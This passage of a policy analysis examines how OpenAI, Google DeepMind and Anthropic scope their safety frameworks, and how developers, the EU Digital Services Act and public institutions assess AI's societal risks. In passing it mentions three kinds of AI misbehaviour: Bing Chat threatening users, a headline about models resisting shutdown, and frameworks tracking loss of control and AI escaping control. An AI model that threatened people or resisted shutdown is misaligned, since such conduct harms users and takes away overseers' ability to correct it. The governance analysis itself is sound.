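OpenAI's earlier framework had a category for persuasion. At that time, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", so a high enough rating for persuasion could have stopped a release. The 2025 version replaced this system. OpenAI now closely tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

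- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
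- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Mass unemployment could meet some of these criteria. If two million people each lost a salary of $50,000 for two years, they would lose $200 billion, which is large enough if lost wages count as economic damage. It is also easy to describe how AI could cause this. But tests of a model do not closely predict what employers will do with it, so the risk would probably fail on measurability. It would also be hard to fit to the last criterion, since job losses build up over years and governments can respond with benefits and retraining.

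A general loss of trust in news is hard to express in deaths or dollars. Concentration of power comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria. It develops slowly, but the last criterion also covers slow harms that nobody can reverse, and a company or government with enough power might be impossible to dislodge. The obstacle is again the lack of a model test that tracks the harm.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit the five criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. It also came close to making the case for government when it wrote that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". That is an argument about who can address the risk, and it doesn't follow that a developer should stop setting thresholds for its models' persuasive power. The developer can measure that power with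 human subjects even if the remedy lies with schools, newspapers or election authorities.

The criteria also allow OpenAI to track harms that don't follow directly from a model's output. It tracks AI self-improvement because faster research could produce new dangers more quickly than people can deal with them, and it says the consequences could be hard to predict. The path from faster research to a catastrophe is at least as indirect as the path from persuasive models to a manipulated election. But the case for tracking self-improvement is stronger because OpenAI can observe the capability in its own laboratories and the danger might be irreversible.

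OpenAI still works on persuasion outside the framework. When it announced the change, it said it would rely on limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations into misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. These measures can catch a group that uses ChatGPT to run a network of fake accounts, but they are less suited to a gradual shift in opinion among people who use the product as OpenAI intends.

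### Manipulation at Google DeepMind, and its return at OpenAI

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches this level if, through its interactions with people in certain high-stakes situations, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that its new tests for this ability include human participants. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, the company has moved from testing capabilities to studying human interaction, but has not studied the systemic layer.

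Google DeepMind labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. In its April 2026 version, the company introduced lower warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for weapons and misaligned AI, but not for manipulation.

Google DeepMind also recommends that developers protect a model that reaches the manipulation level against theft as strongly as models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against costlier protection on the grounds that the harm would develop more slowly and that society has workable defences against large-scale manipulation. No test of a model can check the second claim, because those defences could weaken while the model stayed the same, for example if trust in newspapers fell or election authorities lost their funding. The company's judgement therefore depends on defences that another body would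 have to monitor.

OpenAI's policy on its legal duties counts influence operations, election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes as harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. It has set three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing before release.

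That argument has some merit, because influence operations depend on accounts, audiences and coordination, which a developer can observe only once people are using the model. But a developer's monitoring finds campaigns only on its own service, so a campaign spread across several companies' models might look minor to each of them.

The same policy shows how a definition can leave out diffuse harm. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". The fall in clerks' jobs in the earlier example would not match these, however large it grew, because no single incident causes it. OpenAI's figures are only examples, so other harms could still count, but all four categories on its list are risks of attacks, campaigns or failures of control.

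In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out OpenAI's plans for better monitoring, security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). The plans do not include returning persuasion or other societal harms to the framework.

### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. In it, the company committed to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, and implied that it would pause development if it could not put them in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework with version 3.0, which it has since amended four times.

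The policy covers only catastrophic risk, which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harm from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it considers other risks important too, but wants this policy to focus on its highest priorities. It leaves the rest to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts.

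Of the developers' thresholds, automated research comes closest to a societal risk. Anthropic worries that AI able to replace large teams of top researchers in energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself might rapidly upset the global balance of power. For now, it tests only for automated AI research. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for its own research teams. Both companies have therefore committed to watching for the automation of their own occupation, but they are concerned with how fast AI would then advance, not with what would happen to the researchers.

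Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to more uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding: each developer should make a strong argument that its model does not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely, even by a well-funded group that tries to steal the model. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

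Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The total danger depends on what every leading developer does, so if one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible without government help. The company had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was unclear and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

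Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk they pose is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If testing cannot keep up with models in biology, slower studies of employment or public trust will fall further behind.

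In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund analysed the change for the research organisation GovAI, though they wrote in their own names. They worried most about the loss of the implied promise to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they thought the promise had been weaker than it looked, because a footnote already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals did not match them. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explanation.

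Their other criticism is that Anthropic largely checks its own work. Under version 3, it publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it considers the benefits greater. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Outside review was compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic (2026) reports that in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, the power to request an outside review. This weakens the criticism slightly, because management alone no longer decides whether to request one.

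Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, and they welcomed the new reports. But they argued that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. It proposes this for catastrophic risks, but its reasoning applies at least as well to employment.

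### Each developer's extra contribution

All three companies consider what their rivals are doing when they judge a risk. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little danger. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also say publicly that it is doing so, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

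Each developer may correctly find that its own model adds little to the risk from weapons, even though the models together create a serious danger.

Anthropic has taken a step towards correcting for this by committing to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it believes its own contribution is small. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A similar rule would work well for societal risks. A developer's report on the clerks would then have to include the jobs lost to all four models as well as the few lost to its own.

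### What developers study outside their frameworks

A company may still work on risks that its framework leaves out. OpenAI says it continues to study how persuasive its models are, how they affect users' emotional well-being and whether its products are biased. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for recording where content came from, and has supported state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

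Developers also study how people use their models at work. Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. For the first edition, its researchers used its model Claude to sort millions of conversations by task, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. In September 2025, OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT, which found that more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work. Both studies left out business accounts, where most use by a company such as an insurer would appear, although Anthropic later added data from firms that build Claude into their own software.

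Only the companies could have produced these figures. A statistical office can ask employers whether they use AI, but managers may not know what their staff type into a chatbot. The developer has a record of each request and can see whether a user wants advice on a claim or the model to settle it. It also knows which firms are buying more access and what misuse its filters have caught. When Google DeepMind assesses whether AI is accelerating AI research, it may draw on information about its own progress, which outsiders could not easily reconstruct.

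A developer's records cover only the use of its product. If an insurer starts sending Claude 10,000 claims a day, Anthropic can see the claims but not whether the clerks who used to handle them have moved to other work, left or lost their jobs. Employment records cover what happened to the clerks but not how the insurer uses Claude. Privacy makes it harder to combine the two sets of records, since conversations can contain medical details or trade secrets, but a developer could provide totals by occupation, industry and month without sharing any conversations.

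Developers choose how much of this research to publish. They are also less bound to act on it than on work done under a framework. If a model reaches OpenAI's "high" level for biological weapons, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident and early signs that a coming model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks. No published rule obliges any of the three companies to respond similarly if its economists find that a model is eliminating jobs.

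### A division of labour, or a gap?

A narrow remit can be sensible. A framework guides a developer's decisions about training, protecting and releasing a model, and it works best with risks that the developer can test for in advance and reduce by its own actions. A threshold for unemployment would work poorly because the company could not measure the effect before release, and holding the model back might save very few jobs. Adding such risks could also draw attention away from weapons, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for setting a high bar for severity. A narrow remit is also close to the division of work that Weidinger and colleagues proposed.

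On a less favourable view, the developers have defined a task that suits them and left the rest unassigned. The companies wrote the criteria themselves, and a rule that admits only harms that model tests can track will exclude most societal harms, however serious. The policies meant to cover the rest are mostly rules against misuse, and replacing an insurer's clerks with AI is not misuse. Saeri and colleagues' warning that each actor may leave a shared risk to the others describes this situation well.

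When developers leave out a risk that no one else has agreed to assess, the result is a gap rather than a division of labour. For persuasion, OpenAI can point to C2PA and the state bills it supported, but these help people find out where content came from and do not measure whether AI is changing what the public believes. For unemployment and market power, none of the companies' frameworks identifies who will assess the risk. Statistical offices count jobs, but that does not by itself give them the duty and the means to find out how many AI has eliminated.

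A developer that sincerely regards job losses as a matter for government would also give public statisticians regular figures, in a format the statisticians chose, and would keep doing so when the results were embarrassing. Publishing its own reports on subjects it chooses is useful, but leaves the government dependent on the company's goodwill.

A real division of labour would also include a settled procedure for developers to report unwelcome findings to a public authority, and someone at that authority ready to receive them. OpenAI, for example, would use it if its researchers found that long conversations with its model were making users more extreme in their politics. Google DeepMind comes closest to this, since it aims to inform governments when a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That would include manipulation, at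 least on paper, but not unemployment.

Developers' political conduct may be the most revealing evidence, because a company that says a problem needs a public solution can be judged by whether it helps bring one about. OpenAI's support for the two state bills counts in its favour on persuasion. Anthropic says it promotes its recommendations for the industry through policy advocacy, but in early 2026 Williams and Freund found that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument required.

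## How well have companies assessed their own effects on society?

Most of what AI developers publish about their effects on society is voluntary. Reuel and colleagues carried out the first large survey of it. Between July and October 2025, they collected the reports developers issued with 186 model releases, as well as 248 later sources such as papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models). Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own models alongside rivals' models.

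### What developers publish with a new model

Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven properties of a base system. A report scored 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 if it had only a vague remark, such as that the developer checks for bias, and 2 if it gave a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, but little about the method. It scored 3 if it had enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer got the result. Two annotators independently scored the same 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them. The scores measure detail rather than quality, so a developer could score 3 by fully describing a poor test.

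| Property | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score of companies' release reports | Outside evaluations collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
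| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

The first column of figures covers all 186 releases, including those from universities and public bodies. In the last column, a paper counts once for each model it tests.

Developers' evaluations of their own models averaged 0.77, and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The comparison is less fair to developers than it looks. A release report scored 0 for every property it omitted, whereas an outside study was counted only for the properties it evaluated. Most of the outside papers had also passed peer review, where reviewers tend to demand a full account of the method. Developers' own later studies, which the researchers also counted only where they existed, averaged about 2, based on the published totals. So developers can report in detail when they choose to, and their low overall average is mostly due to how often they leave a subject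 out.

Reuel and colleagues also adjusted for the year, the country, the type of organisation and whether the developer had made the model freely available. The odds of a higher score were still about 9 times lower for developers' reports than for outsiders' on financial costs, and about 100 times lower on unequal performance. The researchers report this gap for all seven properties, but their estimates support it for only six, because there were no outside evaluations of data labour to compare.

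Developers' average scores varied widely. Google had the highest, at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored 0 on every property for all three of its releases. Government organisations that build models were no more open about their own products than companies were. They averaged 0.36, against 0.56 for companies, although they released only 11 of the models and the difference was not statistically reliable.

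### Less detail over time

Reporting on environmental impact fell most clearly. The average score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Scores for bias also fell over the period, but less steadily. They dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third.

Quarterly averages depend on which developers release a model that quarter, so changes within a single company are better evidence. Meta published detailed evaluations of bias with its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only vague mentions with its latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

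OpenAI did not publish fairness results for GPT-3.5 until about a year and a half after releasing it, when many customers had already chosen the model.

### Why developers leave things out

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluations, seven of them at companies or non-profits. One company employee said that firms often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

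The interviewees also said that good tests do not exist for some properties, that designing tests takes a great deal of time, and that some organisations lack the staff. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and data labour, but not for environmental costs, because developers used to report those and then stopped.

Ten people recruited through the researchers' own contacts are not a representative sample of the industry, but their account fits the scores. Sensitive content was the best-covered property, and a university researcher said companies worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation. By the same reasoning, companies would have little interest in studying job losses.

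The survey covered only base systems, so it doesn't directly show how well companies assess societal-level risks. A company that fails to report its energy use may still study AI's effects on employment seriously. Anthropic's release reports scored 0 on environmental costs, but the company also publishes the Economic Index on the use of its models at work.

The survey also gives a reason to keep developers involved: outsiders cannot find out everything. Only a developer knows how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, and what it paid them. Outside evaluations of financial costs typically scored just 1, since outsiders rarely see a developer's accounts. The survey found no evaluation by anyone of the environmental impact of Anthropic's models. Even developers sometimes lack the facts. One interviewee complained that some computing providers will not disclose a data centre's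 postcode, which matters because emissions per unit of electricity vary by location.

### A law that makes companies assess themselves

The closest trial of companies assessing their own effects on a whole society comes from social media and online shopping. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks they create for society. This duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. The DSA calls these risks "systemic", meaning that they arise from how a service is designed, works and is used. The term has a different meaning in EU AI law.

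Each year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, a company must examine whether its service could spread illegal products or content, or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The company pays an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties. It later publishes the assessment and the audit, but may remove confidential passages. The European Commission can demand further information, investigate, and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

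The Commission and national regulators also publish a yearly overview of risks across all the platforms. This resembles the combined view that financial supervisors try to form, but much of the material comes from the companies. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, writes in *First report of the Digital Services Committee on monitoring systemic risks online* that the overview draws on the platforms' own assessments and content moderation reports, audits, independent research and contributions from civil society.

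### What the platforms reported

Nineteen services published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most of them paid too little attention to how platform design contributes to risk. They were also vague about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions, and outside researchers could not get the data to check those conclusions.

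Later rounds did little to change critics' minds. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD compared how the first two sets of reports dealt with elections and public debate, and found no substantive progress in the reports of November 2025. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, writing in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), reviewed the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and doubted that they could provide meaningful transparency or accountability. These groups campaign for stricter enforcement, so they are not neutral, but they reached similar conclusions from different material.

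The reports contain some useful information. Platforms told regulators about covert influence campaigns during national elections, and X reported that harassment led some of its users to censor themselves, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing what an EU report says about systemic risks*. A company has little to gain from admitting that abuse silences its users, so the legal duty to report may have led X to disclose facts it would otherwise have withheld.

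*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how most companies had included generative AI in their assessments by 2026. Google added risks concerning suicide and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that TikTok did not make clear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. Without that total, the figure does not show how well the safeguard worked, because TikTok would have labelled about 95% of AI-generated videos if users had posted 80 million of them, but only about 10% if they had posted 750 million.

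X's assessment shows that a company can describe a risk accurately and still direct attention away from itself. X acknowledged that AI makes it cheaper to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. But it mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere and post on the platform, even though the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images.

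Politics may also influence how companies word their reports. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* describes subtle changes in how American companies wrote about hate speech and misinformation in 2025, as friction grew between the EU and the US. This is consistent with what the AI company employee told Reuel and colleagues about bias.

### What auditors could and could not do

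Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. Pornhub refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row.

As with the claims clerks, one company acting alone may change little, so Pornhub's argument could be partly true. But Pornhub would lose visitors by checking ages, so it is badly placed to judge whether the argument justifies doing nothing. The auditor could publish its disagreement, but it could not force Pornhub or its competitors to check ages.

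### What the Commission found wanting

The Commission has gone furthest in the case of Temu, an online marketplace, which it fined €200 million in May 2026 for its inadequate 2024 risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly examine whether its recommendations and its payments to influencers helped to spread them.

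The Commission could show this because it had its own evidence and did not have to rely only on Temu's account. A testing organisation working for the Commission bought and examined products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could come loose and suffocate a child. Customs and product safety authorities supplied further data.

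The case also took a long time. The Commission opened it in October 2024 and imposed the fine 19 months later. In October 2026, it accepted a plan under which Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its precautions work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so a similar case about an AI model could end long after the developer had withdrawn the model.

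The Commission has fined two other companies under the DSA. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). It fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

Several other cases remain open. In one, the Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), millions of such advertisements had appeared billions of times on users' screens in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The risk appeared in Meta's first four annual assessments and stayed largely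 unchanged, which suggested to the Commission that Meta had failed to learn from experience. Stanciuc reports that Meta firmly rejected the findings and can still reply to the evidence before the Commission decides.

In an earlier preliminary finding, the Commission described Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 as "incomplete and arbitrary". *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, explains that Meta gave too little weight to outside evidence about how many young children use its services.

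TikTok disputes two sets of preliminary findings by the European Commission. In February 2026, the Commission objected to features such as endless scrolling, which it thought could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the Commission's description of the platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In November, the Commission said that TikTok's recommendations could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called this "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The Commission may still change its mind in any of these cases, and a company may have good evidence that it has not published.

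### Lessons for AI developers

The legal duty improved coverage more than depth. Under voluntary reporting, 92% of AI release reports had nothing on data labour. A platform under the DSA must by law address elections and children, but it can write about them in general terms for years. Publication still helps, because regulators and researchers can compare one year's report with the next. For example, the Commission pointed to four largely unchanged assessments that the law had required Meta to write.

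The main failures also happened at different stages. According to the Commission, Temu had hardly looked at its own service, while Meta had identified the risk of fraudulent advertisements but had not studied the fraudsters' methods closely enough or acted effectively. Better measurement alone would not have been enough for Meta, which earns money from advertising and would have to pay for stricter checks on advertisers.

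The fines against Temu and AliExpress concern products that an inspector can buy and test. A platform's effect on an election is much harder to establish, and Liberties and EPD saw no substantive progress on it in the companies' reports. Unemployment caused by AI and loss of trust in news are more like the effect on an election. A regulator that challenged a developer's assessment of these harms would need good evidence of its own, which it could not get from mystery shoppers.

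Another weakness of the trial is that companies write their assessments knowing that the Commission may use them in a case. A frank account of a danger could help prove that the company knew about it, so lawyers have a reason to keep the text general. This may explain some of the vagueness that critics attribute to indifference.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the control of evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, it describes a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used in debates over smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research to cast doubt on the danger, then argued in public that there was too little evidence to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British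 American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the sources of three statements. The statements come from 1965 testimony to the US Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about a California AI bill. All three are calls for firmer evidence before the government acts, and they are hard to tell apart.

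The similar wording in the exercise doesn't show that the evidence is similar. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so a call for more research was a poor excuse for delay. Evidence on AI and employment was still mixed at the end of 2025, and an honest economist could have asked for more. To tell a delaying tactic from reasonable doubt, one has to look at what researchers already know and whether the person asking for evidence is helping to produce it.

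The comparison is stronger on conflicts of interest, because AI companies have a financial interest in the findings and pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. They also criticise a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy because it did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its 17 authors. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

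Companies also disclose selectively. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions that led to it. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the documents in court.

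What AI developers are known to have done is less serious than what tobacco companies did. Internal documents that came out in lawsuits showed that tobacco companies publicly denied dangers of smoking that they understood, whereas Reuel and colleagues found that AI developers leave subjects out, in some cases deliberately. Tobacco companies also told customers not to worry, while leading AI developers have warned loudly that their technology could be catastrophic, though such warnings may also serve a company's interests by making its product sound powerful.

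Fossil fuels are a closer match than tobacco for societal risk. A cigarette mainly harms the person who smokes it, so researchers can compare smokers with non-smokers. Global warming results from the combined emissions of many companies and their customers, and each company can truthfully describe its own share as small. Each of the four developers can likewise truthfully describe its share of the effect on the claims clerks as small.

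Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. They do not conclude that governments should restrict AI before they have evidence. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban on a product, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to assess risks, report incidents or monitor effects after release, because those duties produce the missing knowledge. This argument partly answers critics such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants new rules to wait until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

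One objection is that paperwork burdens developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. This reply is less convincing for small developers, and Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting duties could weigh heavily on them and on organisations in poorer countries. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that evidence is meant to persuade policymakers, and that the information would lead to stricter rules only if it did so.

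In one respect, AI companies control the evidence more tightly than tobacco companies did. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who were publicly funded, linked smoking to lung cancer by asking patients in London hospitals how much they smoked. They needed nothing from the manufacturers, because smokers knew what they had smoked. Researchers studying how insurers use AI could not get the same help from claims clerks, because the records of that use belong to the developers and the insurers.

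## Which public institutions are placed to assess and act on which risks?

Governments hold much of the evidence that AI developers lack, but it is spread across many institutions. A tax office has records of who has stopped receiving a salary, a competition authority can demand a company's contracts, and an AI security institute may have tested a model before its public release. The table below matches eight kinds of public body to the risks for which they have the most useful data. The exact powers of these bodies differ between countries.

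| Public body | Risks it is best placed to assess | Data | Powers | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security institutes | Weapons uplift, cyberattacks, loss of control, persuasion | Tests of models, sometimes before release; experiments with volunteers | Usually none over developers | Models that companies withhold; effects in workplaces and markets |
| Statistical offices and labour ministries | Unemployment, falling pay | Surveys of households and employers; tax and benefit records | Offices can make some surveys compulsory; ministries run benefits and training | Which AI products employers use, and for what |
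| Central banks and financial regulators | Unstable markets; many firms depending on one model | Regular reports from the firms they license | Inspections, fines, withdrawal of licences | Developers and other firms without a financial licence |
| Competition authorities | Market power | Contracts, prices and internal documents | Can demand documents, block mergers and fine companies | Political power; dominance that breaks no rule |
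| Election and media regulators | Manipulated campaigns, false synthetic content | Campaign spending, complaints, platforms' reports | Vary widely; often fines or orders against campaigns, broadcasters or platforms | Private conversations with chatbots; a slow loss of trust |
| Health agencies | Injury, mental illness, unsafe medical AI | Health records; reports of faulty devices | Can approve or withdraw medical products | General chatbots that people ask for medical advice |
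| Legislatures | Any risk, and above all how much of it to accept | Witnesses, audits, research services | Laws, budgets, inquiries | Little continuous data of their own |
| International scientific panels | Risks that cross borders | Published studies from many countries | None | Companies' unpublished records; very recent events |

Labour ministries are fairly well placed to deal with unemployment caused by AI, because they already respond to job losses whatever the cause. Existing bodies are poorly placed to deal with a loss of trust in information. Election regulators mostly watch campaigns, and media regulators mostly deal with particular broadcasts, posts or platforms. A statistical office could ask people every year how far they trust the news, but it would have no duty to find out why the answers changed. No single body covers concentration of power. A competition authority can investigate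 a dominant company but has no authority over a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens.

Scientific panels can assess the widest range of risks but have the least power to act on them. Bengio and colleagues cover misuse, structural and societal risks in a single report but exclude policy recommendations. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose yearly report must likewise be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Such panels can tell a labour ministry what economists in other countries have found, but they depend on others to collect the data.

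### What the UK institute dropped and kept

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to The Independent, then prime minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also gain a team to work on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

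In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a clarification, describing the security risks as the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". This account is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, which included bias and misinformation in the institute's scope from the start.

Kyle said his own department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for discrimination by AI systems. Paying for remedies is useful, but it does not show how much discrimination AI causes across the country. A government can therefore stop assessing a risk even though it has given another team responsibility for it.

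The institute kept more of its societal work than its new name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, AI systems that escape control, human influence, and "societal resilience". The institute describes the last of these as new for 2025, the same year it dropped bias. Its researchers plan to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI by combining usage data with interviews, case studies and visits. They then want to model how large-scale risks develop, such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets when many AI agents interact, the mass spread of AI-generated content, and threats to economic stability from labour market changes.

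This is systemic impact evaluation in Weidinger and colleagues' framework, and it covers unemployment and part of the problem of trust. The institute's examples don't include market power, but it calls the list a sample. The human influence team covers manipulation, mostly through laboratory studies of how AI affects the people who use it. The team also surveys the public, and found that most British respondents wanted chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

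The results so far concern AI models more than their effects on society. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the growing use of AI to research political issues and the growing persuasiveness of models as early signs of a wider impact. Neither finding establishes whether AI has changed how people vote or whom they trust.

The AI Security Institute also funds outside research on societal risks. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for 20 projects on risks to systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport. Grants of this size can start useful research, but a permanent survey of how employers use AI would need annual funding.

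### The US centre and NIST's programme

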